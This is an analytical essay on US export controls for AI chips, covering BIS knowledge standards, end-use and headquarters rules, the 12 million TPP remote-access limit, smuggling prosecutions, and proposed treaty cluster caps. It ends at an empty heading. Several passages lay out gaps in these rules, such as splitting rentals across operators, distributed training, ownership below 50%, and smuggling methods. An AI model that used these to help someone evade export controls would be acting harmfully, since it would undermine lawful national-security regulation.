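Under an end-use rule, a seller must apply for a licence if it knows that the buyer will put a chip to a forbidden use, even if the chip falls below every performance threshold. A distributor may send a thousand RTX 5080 gaming cards to a wholesaler in Shanghai without a licence from BIS, but not if it knows that they are for a Chinese army laboratory. Only the seller's knowledge differs between the two cases, so how much these rules cover depends largely on the legal meaning of "knowledge".

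### What counts as knowledge

Under American export law, a seller can "know" something without being certain of it. The definition in BIS's regulations includes awareness of a "high probability" that a fact is true or will become true. Investigators can infer that awareness if the seller consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. A seller therefore has knowledge if he stops asking questions because he suspects the answers, but not if he checks a customer properly and is deceived by a good forgery. The definition gives no percentage, which leaves plenty of room for argument about customers who only seem odd.

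BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not" in the definition of knowledge and adding a "reasonable person" standard. These changes would have made it easier to hold careless sellers responsible, but the current definition still has the old wording.

BIS has nevertheless become stricter in applying the knowledge standard. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) describes a July 2025 settlement that depended on what an exporter had reason to know, not just on what it knew. The exporter, the American chip design software maker Cadence, pleaded guilty over sales between 2015 and 2021 to China's National University of Defense Technology, which BIS had put on the Entity List in 2015 for its supercomputing work. The Congressional Research Service puts the penalties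 at about $213 million and NYU at $140 million, probably because the criminal and civil settlements gave credit for each other's payments.

BIS publishes warning signs, or "red flags", for sellers. Examples include a customer who has no obvious need for the product, turns down routine installation, or gives a freight company's address as the final destination. A seller who sees a red flag must find a convincing explanation or apply for a licence before shipping.

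In May 2025 BIS advised sellers of AI chips to look more closely at any data centre able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips, according to *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. Ten megawatts is enough for 6,000 to 8,000 H100s. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3 would have drawn about 3 megawatts, so a similar cluster would not have prompted the extra review.

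The November 2026 rule limits the total computing power that data centres may provide to Chinese companies. A chip seller must now also collect the data centre's own checks on its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information, BIS presumes that the seller has knowledge of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt first (National Law Review, 2026). Before this rule, a seller could more easily argue that it had asked and learned nothing.

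### Notices to a named seller

BIS can also tell a company directly that it needs a licence, which lawyers call an "is informed" notice. Under BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, a senior official can give the notice to one company, even orally, as long as a signed letter follows within two working days. The company can then no longer claim ignorance about the product or buyer the notice covers.

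BIS used letters to individual companies to restrict TSMC's work for Chinese chip designers in November 2024 and Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, without having to rewrite a threshold or wait for public comments. But a letter to one seller does not bind its competitors, and outsiders may not learn the terms.

Officials must also be willing to send the letter. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore under investigation for diverting chips to China. President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

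### Military use and military buyers

The military end-use rule, the most general example of the method, requires a licence if the seller knows that an item is intended, even in part, for a military purpose or a military buyer in China. Military purposes include building the item into a weapon, and anything that contributes to developing, producing, running or repairing one. Military buyers include the armed forces, the national police, and any company whose work is intended to support military purposes. BIS publishes a list of these buyers, but it does not cover all of those in China, so sellers must identify the rest themselves. Licence applications face a presumption of denial.

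For China, the rule covers only listed items. Since 2020 the list has included ordinary processors, computers and mass-market encryption products, so it covers gaming cards and laptops. For Russia and Belarus, the rule covers every item under American jurisdiction. A companion rule, BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, also covers every such item and applies to China, so even the cheapest phone chip needs a licence if the seller knows it is for Chinese military intelligence.

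An older rule covers general-purpose microprocessors. BIS's *Part 744* gives cruise missiles, targeting radar and reconnaissance drones as examples of their military uses. These examples fit a processor inside a weapon much better than a cluster training a general model. The rule also depends on what the seller knows at the time of export. If an internet company used the chips to train a chatbot and offered it to the army two years later, the rule would normally not have applied to the chips.

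### Training models for Chinese companies

BIS tried to extend end-use rules to AI training on 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS (2025) stated that access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable military-intelligence and weapons uses in China, other arms-embargoed countries and Macau. It listed three activities that might need permission:

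- A seller supplies chips to a cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train models for a company headquartered in one of those places.
- A provider that already owns the chips starts using them this way.
- An American citizen or company helps with the training.

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia bought H100s in 2024 to serve local banks and now rents them to a Chinese AI developer. Although the chips haven't moved, BIS treats the change of use or user as a transfer within the country, which can require a licence, as an export can.

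The statement's most important ambiguity is whether knowing where a customer is headquartered is enough to require a licence. A licence may be necessary when someone knows that the model will be used for weapons or military intelligence, but the statement describes the three activities only by the location of the customer's headquarters. A cloud provider may know that its customer is Chinese but not who will use the finished model. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* warns that the statement puts providers on notice, which may let BIS impute knowledge to them. That would stretch the definition of knowledge, since a *potential* for military use is well short of a high probability.

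BIS also threatened to put foreign companies on the Entity List for such training even if they broke no rule, which a cloud company that depends on American chips might fear more than a fine. The statement sets no minimum size for a training run, so its wording covers a small translation model as well as a frontier one.

### The case for regulating use

A well-aimed end-use rule affects almost no consumer trade. A shop selling a console has no reason to suspect a forbidden use, and a student training an image classifier on a gaming PC does nothing the rule prohibits. No one needs to calculate a performance score or decide whether a card is "designed or marketed" for data centres. The rule also does not go out of date as phones get faster.

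End-use rules can cover large clusters built from chips that would not need an export licence individually. Since October 2022, BIS has required a licence for many ordinary chips and computers if the seller knows they are for a supercomputer in China. The rule defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform 200 quadrillion 32-bit calculations a second, or 100 quadrillion 64-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly a room 20 metres square and 3 metres high. The RTX 4090D gaming card can do about 73 trillion 32-bit calculations a second, so about 2,700 of them in one room would count as a supercomputer, although their combined TPP is only that of some 800 H100s. An exporter that knowingly supplied such a cluster would need a licence, but gamers could still buy the same card.

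Reducing a chip's performance, as Nvidia did with the H20, does not get around this end-use rule. A buyer could still get around it by spreading the cards through a larger building or hiding the plan from the seller.

### What the seller cannot see

The seller has to judge how the chips will be used from the evidence available at the time of sale, and buyers can change their minds later. BIS can hold the new user responsible, but it has to learn of the change first, and the user may be a foreign company with no assets in the United States.

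Civilian and military work can also share the same servers. The Congressional Research Service reports that firms in strategic industries in China must sometimes take a partner with government ties. A university can use one cluster for both weather models and hypersonic missile work. The military rule covers an item intended only partly for military use, but the seller will usually hear just about the civilian use.

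Resellers make it harder for a manufacturer to know where its chips end up. A manufacturer may know its distributor well but know nothing about the distributor's customers. One company that lies can mislead every seller before it in the chain, even if those sellers truthfully report what they were told.

Training is also hard to recognise. An outsider can estimate a data centre's size from its electricity supply and cooling equipment, but can't tell whether it is training models, since serving a popular chatbot can keep thousands of accelerators just as busy. The cloud provider knows how many linked chips a customer rents and for how long, so it could notice a two-month job on 2,000 of them. But the customer can divide work among several accounts or providers, and reinforcement learning looks partly like ordinary use of a model. The provider also can't tell from the traffic whether the finished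 model will help a bank or an army. The company that sold the chips has none of this information unless the data centre shares its records.

### From use to headquarters

These problems help explain why American rules increasingly depend on who the buyer is. Before 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service, BIS waived licence requirements on some exports to Chinese military companies if the items were for civilian use. It then tightened the requirements for military buyers. In October 2023 it extended this approach to AI chips by requiring a licence to export them to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, even if the buyer was elsewhere.

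A company's headquarters is much easier to check than its plans, but a test based on headquarters makes no allowance for harmless use. Before November 2026, for example, a Chinese carmaker's factory in Thailand needed a licence for a restricted accelerator used only to inspect paintwork, while an independent Singaporean company could buy the same chip without one and rent time on it to a Chinese AI laboratory. The November 2026 rule requires a licence in both cases, because it covers such chips going to Thailand or Singapore unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. The headquarters test spares consumer goods only because BIS applies it to chips that exceed the performance thresholds.

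Exporters also asked whether the test still applied. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved it from § 744.23 of the regulations to § 742.6 (Holland & Knight, 2026), and BIS had then stopped enforcing that rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the requirement still applied worldwide. A BIS spokesperson told Quartz that the guidance only clarified requirements in place since 2023 (Tolomia, 2026).

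Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries had reportedly bought hundreds of thousands of advanced chips in the meantime. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* suggests this could explain a 366% jump in AI chip shipments to Malaysia, though other companies were also building data centres there. Many of these purchases may have been violations, but they didn't require smuggling.

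Companies can also reorganise to avoid rules that apply to named firms. After Huawei sold its phone brand Honor to a consortium linked to the Chinese government, it reportedly moved some research teams and technology to Honor as well. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed working with American suppliers. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions on certain listed companies to any firm they owned at least half of, but it suspended that extension from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026. Such a rule is hard to evade by opening a subsidiary, but an owner can keep its stake at 49%, and sellers need reliable ownership records to comply.

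### The dispute over "for an entity"

The headquarters test covered chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in an embargoed country. Everyone agreed that this included chips a Chinese company would own. It is less clear whether it included a chip that stays in a Malaysian company's data centre while a Chinese customer rents its computing power.

BIS now reads them to include such a chip if companies covered by the test are its "exclusive or primary" remote users, meaning they use more than half of the data centre's computing power. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS also says companies in violation should report themselves. The National Law Review objects that the new reading makes the rental ban retroactive to 2023, although the rule never expressly mentioned renting.

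Much of the record supports the critics. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS had also urged Congress to pass a bill giving it power over remote access. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced the bill, told Congress that existing physical controls did not cover remote access. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. The May 2025 statement also supports the critics, because it tied the need for a licence to weapons and military-intelligence uses. If data centres serving mainly Chinese customers already needed a licence for any use, most of that warning would have been unnecessary for them.

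BIS can reasonably reply that the older opinions concerned the service a cloud provider sells, whereas the 2023 rule concerns the physical export of a chip, and someone can buy a chip "for" a customer without handing it over. This argument is stronger for a data centre built around one Chinese tenant than for one where Chinese companies happen to rent 51% of the capacity, a share the seller could hardly have predicted in 2023. Criminal convictions require a wilful violation, so prosecutors would probably struggle to win convictions over past rentals that lawyers had considered legal, though BIS could still seek civil penalties.

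### Smuggling and prosecutions

Smugglers get around the knowledge test by giving sellers false information. Estimates of how many chips they move vary widely. The Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Epoch AI's estimate, the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, covers a longer period, up to the end of 2025.

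The table below lists the main federal cases announced since late 2025. The amounts and methods are prosecutors' allegations, except where the table shows a guilty plea.

| Announced | Goods | Method |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Hundreds of Nvidia GPUs, including at least 50 H200s | A front company called Janford Realtor, with money wired from China |
| December 2025 | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, exported or nearly so | False labels and paperwork; a Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty |
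| March 2026 | At least $510 million of Super Micro servers | Orders through a company in Southeast Asia, with dummy servers to fool auditors |
| October 2026 | More than $300 million of servers | Shipments through Malaysia and Singapore with false destinations |

*Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia, 2025) describes the Janford case. *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (The Wire China, 2026) notes that the Justice Department announced the December case, Operation Gatekeeper, on the day President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China, so Washington was about to license a product the defendants had been smuggling.

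The March case is the largest. Prosecutors charged a senior vice president of the American server maker Super Micro and two associates with having the Southeast Asian company order $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). The executive, who co-founded Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which said the men had broken its policies. If the allegations are true, the company's customer checks failed because a member of its own board was evading them.

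In the October indictment, one order of 27 servers with H100s cost $7.6 million, or about $35,000 a chip if each server held the usual eight. At that price, the $970 million of goods in the last three cases would be about 28,000 H100s, or 4% of Epoch AI's central estimate of the amount smuggled. If all $2.5 billion of the Super Micro orders reached China, the share would be about 13%. Both shares would be higher if the goods included newer chips, which offer more computing power for the money. Even so, most of the smuggling that Epoch AI estimates has probably not led to charges.

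### Who checks

Inspectors can visit buyers after delivery. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records and inspected Megaspeed in person. A criminal investigation followed in 2025, and Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list by June of that year, according to a government timeline in NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Megaspeed says its business is lawful. The case suggests that BIS can find a suspicious buyer, but only after the buyer has its chips. The Congressional Research Service says BIS has had trouble inspecting even licensed buyers in China.

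BIS has few people for this work. It had roughly 600 employees in 2024, many of whom write rules and review licences, and as of early 2025 a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia. Congress gave the whole agency about $191 million for 2025, less than a tenth of the value of the Super Micro orders, and about $235 million for 2026. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, also compares the agency's funds with the much larger value of the alleged traffic. According to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), the grey market is growing faster than the system meant to contain it. Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify where their AI chips are.

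An end-use rule for ordinary chips would need even more investigators. The servers in these cases needed a licence for China because of what they contained, so officials who found one there without a licence had evidence of a crime. A pallet of RTX 5080s in Shenzhen is legal unless someone can prove what the buyer planned and what the seller knew. With a few hundred enforcement staff, BIS could investigate a handful of very large orders, but not the wider trade in gaming cards.

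## Can a rule count total computing power instead of judging each chip?

Training a leading AI model takes far more chips than a consumer would own, so a government could focus less on what one chip can do and more on how many chips a customer can use at once. BIS measures the combined computing power of a group of chips as "aggregate TPP", the sum of each chip's total processing performance (TPP).

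The table compares several systems against the limit of 12 million that BIS adopted in November 2026 for computing power that foreign data centres provide to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries.

| System | Aggregate TPP | Compared with 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 14 Pro | under 300 | under 0.003% |
| Gaming PC with an RTX 5090 | 6,700 | 0.06% |
| Server with eight RTX 4090s | 42,000 | 0.4% |
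| University cluster of 96 RTX 5090s | 640,000 | 5% |
| DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s | 32 million | 2.7 times |
| xAI's first Colossus data centre, 2024 | 1.6 billion | 130 times |

Nvidia's best data-centre chip of 2025 had about eight times the TPP of its best gaming card, but Colossus had more than 200,000 times the TPP of a PC with that card. Officials could therefore set a limit on total TPP ten times too high or too low without restricting any household. The limit would also last, because the best gaming card's TPP has doubled about every three and a half years, and at that rate one card would take nearly forty years to reach 12 million.

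A total is harder to observe than one chip's performance. A chip's TPP can be calculated from its datasheet, but a total depends on who can use which chips, and where. A total also measures speed, and the size of a training run is speed multiplied by time, so a customer under the limit can still train a larger model by taking longer.

### The 2022 supercomputer rule

BIS first regulated total computing power in October 2022, in its end-use rule for supercomputers in China. The rule's limit is 200 quadrillion 32-bit calculations a second. An H100 can do about 67 trillion, so roughly 3,000 of them reach the limit.

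Weapons simulations, one of the Bureau of Industry and Security's main concerns in 2022, usually need 32-bit or 64-bit precision. AI training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which the rule does not count. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which add up to about 137 quadrillion 32-bit calculations a second. That is two thirds of the limit, so the cluster would not have counted as a supercomputer on its own.

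The volume condition, 41,600 cubic feet, seems meant to distinguish one machine from a collection of scattered computers. That volume fits 400 racks, each four feet square and six and a half feet tall. If each rack held one server with eight H100s, the 3,200 chips would just exceed the computing limit. Read literally, the rule would let a builder stay below that limit in a hall of any length by leaving every second rack position empty, though this would require a larger building and longer cables.

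A bigger gap was that the rule applied to supercomputers in China, so a Chinese company could rent the same machine in another country. According to Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster*, BIS acknowledged in October 2023 that rented capacity could undermine its controls and said it was still working out a response.

### Quotas in the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* in January 2025, in the final week of the Biden administration. The rule required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips almost anywhere and limited how many each country could receive.

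Eighteen countries, mostly close allies, had no quota. Most others could each install 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). That equals about 50,000 H100s. Every quota was the same size, so Iceland could have imported as many chips as India. BIS could double a country's quota if its government promised to protect the chips. Countries under an arms embargo kept their existing restrictions.

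Some customers could buy outside their country's quota. In an example from BIS's guidance, chips licensed for an ordinary company count against the quota of the country where it operates. Once BIS approves the company as a "national validated end user", it gets its own allocation, and its chips no longer count against the country's quota. The White House said these company allocations could reach 320,000 advanced GPUs over two years, more than six times a country's quota.

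A customer could also buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. The White House described this as "roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs", according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). This small-order exception would have spared nearly every university and hospital. It would also have allowed substantial training, since 1,700 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed complete 10^25 operations in under six months.

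A single cluster built with a country's whole quota could have completed 10^26 operations in about two months, so the quotas were too generous to keep frontier training out of most countries. They would still have limited how many chips could leak from any one country and kept the very largest clusters in the United States and allied countries.

The Diffusion Rule restricted rented computing power by counting the operations used to train a model. It controlled the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It also presumed that certain rentals would lead to an illegal export of such weights, which in effect stopped cloud companies from training models that large for Chinese customers.

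The chip industry complained that the rule reached consumer products, and Nvidia vice president Ned Finkle wrote in January 2025 that it would control technology already widely available in gaming PCs. This was true in a narrow sense, because the worldwide licence requirement covered entry 3A090.a, which includes the RTX 4090. But the rule also extended the licence exception for gaming cards to more countries, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, and BIS's guidance suggests that only licensed chips counted against a quota. A shop in Warsaw could probably have kept selling RTX 4090s without using any of Poland's quota, though its supplier would have had more paperwork.

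BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before its main requirements were due to take effect, so nobody had to comply. The Commerce Department proposed another tiered scheme in March 2026 but withdrew it a little over a week later, after the industry objected, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*.

### The 12 million limit

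The remote access rule also regulates total computing power, but only for customers from embargoed destinations. BIS wants to keep them from training advanced models on large numbers of rented chips, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The agency cites the risks of faster development of weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks on critical infrastructure and shifts in the military balance.

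ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (2026) estimates that renting provides about a fifth of China's AI computing power. Among chips suitable for training the most advanced models, the share is a third, equivalent to 1.2 million H100s. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation cites a White House statement that the Chinese developer Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand.

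Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to any foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. BIS allows no licence exceptions and reviews applications case by case.

The first four rows below are National Law Review's calculations. The last applies the same method to the speeds Nvidia advertises for Rubin.

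| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 to 200,000 | 61 to 86 |

With H100s, the limit allows 94 ordinary servers. With Rubin, a single rack of 72 chips might exceed it.

All the covered customers at a data centre share one limit. Suppose ten Chinese game studios each rent ten eight-chip H100 servers from the same operator. Together they rent 800 chips, so the operator comes under the rule, although no studio could train much with its 80. A Chinese developer that rents 700 H100s from each of twenty unrelated operators has 14,000 chips, but none of the operators exceeds the limit.

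According to WilmerHale, the total includes only chips on the control list and equipment that contains them. RTX 5080s are not on the list, so a data centre could offer Chinese customers 4,000 of them, with a combined TPP above 14 million, and stay outside the rule. If it offered 1,800 RTX 5090s, which are listed, the rule would apply. Counting only listed chips spares most consumer trade, but it also misses large clusters of cards just below the single-chip threshold.

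### How much training fits below the limit?

TPP is speed multiplied by bit length, so dividing 12 million by 16 gives a speed of 750,000 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, or 7.5 × 10^17. Chips in a training cluster spend much of their time waiting for data. If they reach 40% of their rated speed, a fair assumption for a well-run cluster, they do 3 × 10^17 useful operations a second. The 8-bit column assumes the chips run twice as fast at half the precision.

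| Size of training run | Time at 16 bits | Time at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 39 days | 19 days |
| 10^25 operations | 13 months | 6 months |
| 10^26 operations | over 10 years | over 5 years |

The largest training runs passed 10^26 operations in 2025. Epoch AI argues that nine months is the longest run that makes economic sense. If so, a customer just below the limit can reach about 7 × 10^24 operations at 16 bits, or twice that at 8 bits. Even the 8-bit total is less than a seventh of 10^26.

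ChinaTalk calls a cluster of this size "very small", which is fair by the standards of 2026, but it would have been useful two years earlier. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours, which 750 H100s would supply in about five months. A Chinese start-up could repeat the training of one of the best open models of late 2024 on rented chips, and the company renting them out would not need a licence.

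A higher limit would spare more ordinary customers. At 120 million TPP, or about 7,600 H100s, a training run of 10^26 operations would take more than a year, but one of 10^25 would take only 39 days. BIS's lower limit makes more sense if it wants to slow the development of strong models generally, not just those at the frontier.

### Ways to stay under

A developer who can train well with 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek largely did, gets twice as much training from the same allowance as one who uses 16-bit numbers. The newest chips, such as the B300, usually give a customer less training for the same allowance, because TPP counts their 4-bit speed and few developers train with 4-bit numbers. The 222 B300s that fit under the limit do only about two thirds as much 16-bit arithmetic as the 757 H100s that would fit.

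Renting chips for longer is a more effective way around the limit, which depends on how much capacity customers can use at once, regardless of how long they use it. A data centre that offers a Chinese university 2,000 H100s for one day exceeds the limit, while one that rents 750 H100s to a Chinese developer for three years stays within it and provides about 400 times as much computing.

BIS anticipated that operators might split a large cluster among several buildings, so it adds up capacity across "linked data centres", sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data "as a unified whole". Greenberg Traurig notes that digital links count as well as physical ones, so an operator that pools four sites with 200 H100s each for its Chinese customers is over the limit.

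It is less clear how such a rule applies when the customer connects the sites. Suppose a developer rents 750 H100s from each of twenty unrelated operators and trains one model across all of them, using a method such as DiLoCo, in which the sites exchange updates only occasionally. With no loss of efficiency, the 15,000 chips would finish 10^26 operations in a little over six months. The sites would arguably be working as a unified whole, but each operator would see only a small customer sending some data over the internet. In practice the run would be slower and the model probably worse. Separate sites are far more useful for work that divides easily, such as serving users, generating training data or running many small experiments.

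The rule covers access to computing power whatever the customer does with it, including running finished models. Operators therefore don't have to distinguish training from heavy use, and a developer cannot avoid the rule by describing reinforcement learning as inference. But the rule also applies to Chinese companies that only want to offer a chatbot abroad. If an H100 produces 3,000 tokens a second from a medium-sized model while serving many users, and each user reads ten tokens a second, 750 chips serve about 225,000 people at once. Most businesses would never need that much capacity, but a popular app would.

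The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Malaysian operator would need a licence to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese company, but this rule would not stop the same company from renting 100,000 from an American operator. ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this.

### Changes of use and customer records

If a data centre takes on Chinese customers after its chips arrive, the operator needs permission for the change of use, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Anyone who ships advanced chips without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement, according to the National Law Review.

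Operators that already provided a "significant" amount of computing power to covered companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not define "significant", although BIS seems to mean the 12 million limit.

A seller must collect customer checks from the data centre, and these must cover indirect control as well as ownership. Greenberg Traurig says this is meant to stop companies from using spin-offs or restructurings to hide their connections. The test is broad, because a 30% shareholder may control a company through voting rights or a board seat, and the operator cannot see that control from a company register.

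Holland & Knight explains that a data centre can also fall under the rule through indirect access, when a customer from another country trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. This covers a Chinese company that rents computing power through a friendly firm in Singapore. Read broadly, the rule might also cover a European start-up that rents 800 H100s in Malaysia and sells a customer-service model to a Chinese carmaker.

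### The exemption for recommender systems

Social media companies and online shops use large numbers of accelerators to decide what to show each user. The remote access rule exempts data centres that provide computing power to covered companies solely for this purpose, if the exporter files a report with BIS. A "commercial recommender system" must be designed and used exclusively to "rank, filter, or suggest commercial products, services, or content". A system that generates new text, images, sound, video or software does not qualify, even if it also makes recommendations.

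This spares a large commercial use of chips that has little to do with frontier training. A Chinese video app can use thousands of H100s in Singapore to recommend clips to users there, even though the same chips could train a language model.

Like other end-use rules, the exemption is hard to enforce because it depends on evidence of how the chips are used. An accelerator that ranks videos during the day can train a model at night. The operator may notice a long job on many linked chips, but that could be a recommender system's regular retraining. The word "exclusively" makes the legal position simple, since any other use ends the exemption, but it may also exclude some harmless systems. For example, a shop's recommender would no longer qualify if it started generating a sentence to explain each suggestion.

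### Does BIS have the power to do this?

The Commerce Department considered regulating computing services as early as the mid-2000s, but its lawyers concluded that it lacked the authority, Fedasiuk told the Hindustan Times. In August 2026 a lawyer at Baker McKenzie told The Information that it was "widely acknowledged" that the department could not regulate remote access, Tom's Hardware reports.

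BIS can reply, as in the dispute over "for an entity", that it is regulating chips, not services. The Export Control Reform Act defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. A new tenant arguably changes both. Critics can answer that the data centre still owns and runs the chip, so the tenant is buying a service and is not the chip's end user.

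The rule seems legally safest for new sales, because BIS can block exports for purposes it objects to. It is weakest for chips already installed abroad, where the chips stay in place and only the customer changes. Even if BIS lost that part in court, it would keep considerable leverage, because it can restrict future chip sales to operators that carry on without a licence, and a cloud company that cannot buy the next generation soon loses customers.

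### Is the burden reasonable?

WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low", less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule let a customer buy each year without a licence. The comparison makes the new rule look a little stricter than it is, because the older limit applied to all customers in most of the world, while the new one counts only capacity for covered companies. A Brazilian bank can install 5,000 H100s in a data centre without reaching the limit, provided it does not serve Chinese companies.

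BIS expects only about a hundred more licence applications a year. Checking customers who turn out to be harmless is likely to be the larger burden. Every seller to a foreign data centre has to show that it asked about the data centre's customers, even if none of them are Chinese companies. Foreign data centres run by American companies are not exempt from the new limit either.

Some of this is easy. A data centre with 500 H100s and no links to others cannot exceed the limit, so its size alone should be enough to show that it complies. Larger operators already keep billing records that show how much capacity each customer uses. Tracing ownership is harder, especially for a cloud company with thousands of small customers who sign up online. BIS could reduce the work by letting operators ignore customers who use less than some small amount of capacity, such as one server, unless there were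 signs that several had the same owner.

The benefits depend on enforcement. ChinaTalk estimates that the rule could add about six months to the American lead in computing power. But it doubts whether the Commerce Department will use the rule, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has been accused of stalling an earlier crackdown on chip diversion.

### Cluster limits in proposed treaties

People who want to limit frontier training everywhere, including in the United States, have proposed treaties that also count total computing power. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that considers superhuman AI an extinction risk, published a draft in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require countries to put any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. Two of MIRI's leaders,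 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, suggested a lower cluster limit of eight leading 2024 GPUs in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), proposed higher caps of 10^27 operations for training and 10^20 operations a second for running a model.

The table converts these limits, and the American ones, into H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit speed.

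| Limit | Approximate H100s | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 8 | 10 years | 1,000 years |
| MIRI draft treaty | 16 | 5 years | 500 years |
| Remote access rule | 758 | 39 days | over 10 years |
| Diffusion Rule, yearly small orders | 1,700 | 17 days | nearly 5 years |
| Supercomputer rule | 3,000 | 10 days | under 3 years |
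| Diffusion Rule, country quota | 50,000 | 14 hours | 2 months |
| Aguirre's speed cap | 100,000 | 7 hours | 1 month |

The MIRI limit follows from its ban on training. An unmonitored group with 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, which would give inspectors a chance to find it. The remote access limit would not serve that purpose, because a cluster just below that limit could finish such a run in under six weeks.

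A treaty of this kind would not require anyone to trace a customer's ownership, because every cluster above the limit would count, regardless of who used it. It would need the consent of the United States and China, and inspectors with access to data centres in both. BIS's rules depend only on its control over chips and the American technology used to make them, but they cannot limit clusters of Chinese-made chips in China.

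A lower treaty limit comes closer to covering ordinary equipment. Sixteen H100s, the MIRI limit, have the same total TPP as about 48 RTX 4090s, so an internet café with fifty high-end gaming PCs could exceed it if the treaty counted gaming cards. The university cluster of 96 RTX 5090s would have more than twice the computing power that the MIRI limit allows without monitoring, but would use about a twentieth of the American allowance.

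## Could chips enforce the limits themselves?

BIS depends on sellers and data centres to tell it how much computing power a customer has. It would have less need to ask if chips could work together at full speed only in small groups, because a buyer could not easily combine thousands of them for frontier training. According to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), BIS asked in October 2023 for "hardware-based technical solutions" that would limit the training of large models, and said it could exempt chips with such features from 3A090 and from 4A090, the entry for computers containing 3A090 chips.

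In January 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published a working paper by Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues on chips that enforce limits themselves. Its abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, covers policy aims, likely attacks and defences against them. RAND's "Fixed Set" mechanism limits which chips can exchange data quickly, and its "Offline Licensing" mechanism slows a chip whose licence has run out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes both and rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use.

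### Fixed groups and capped links

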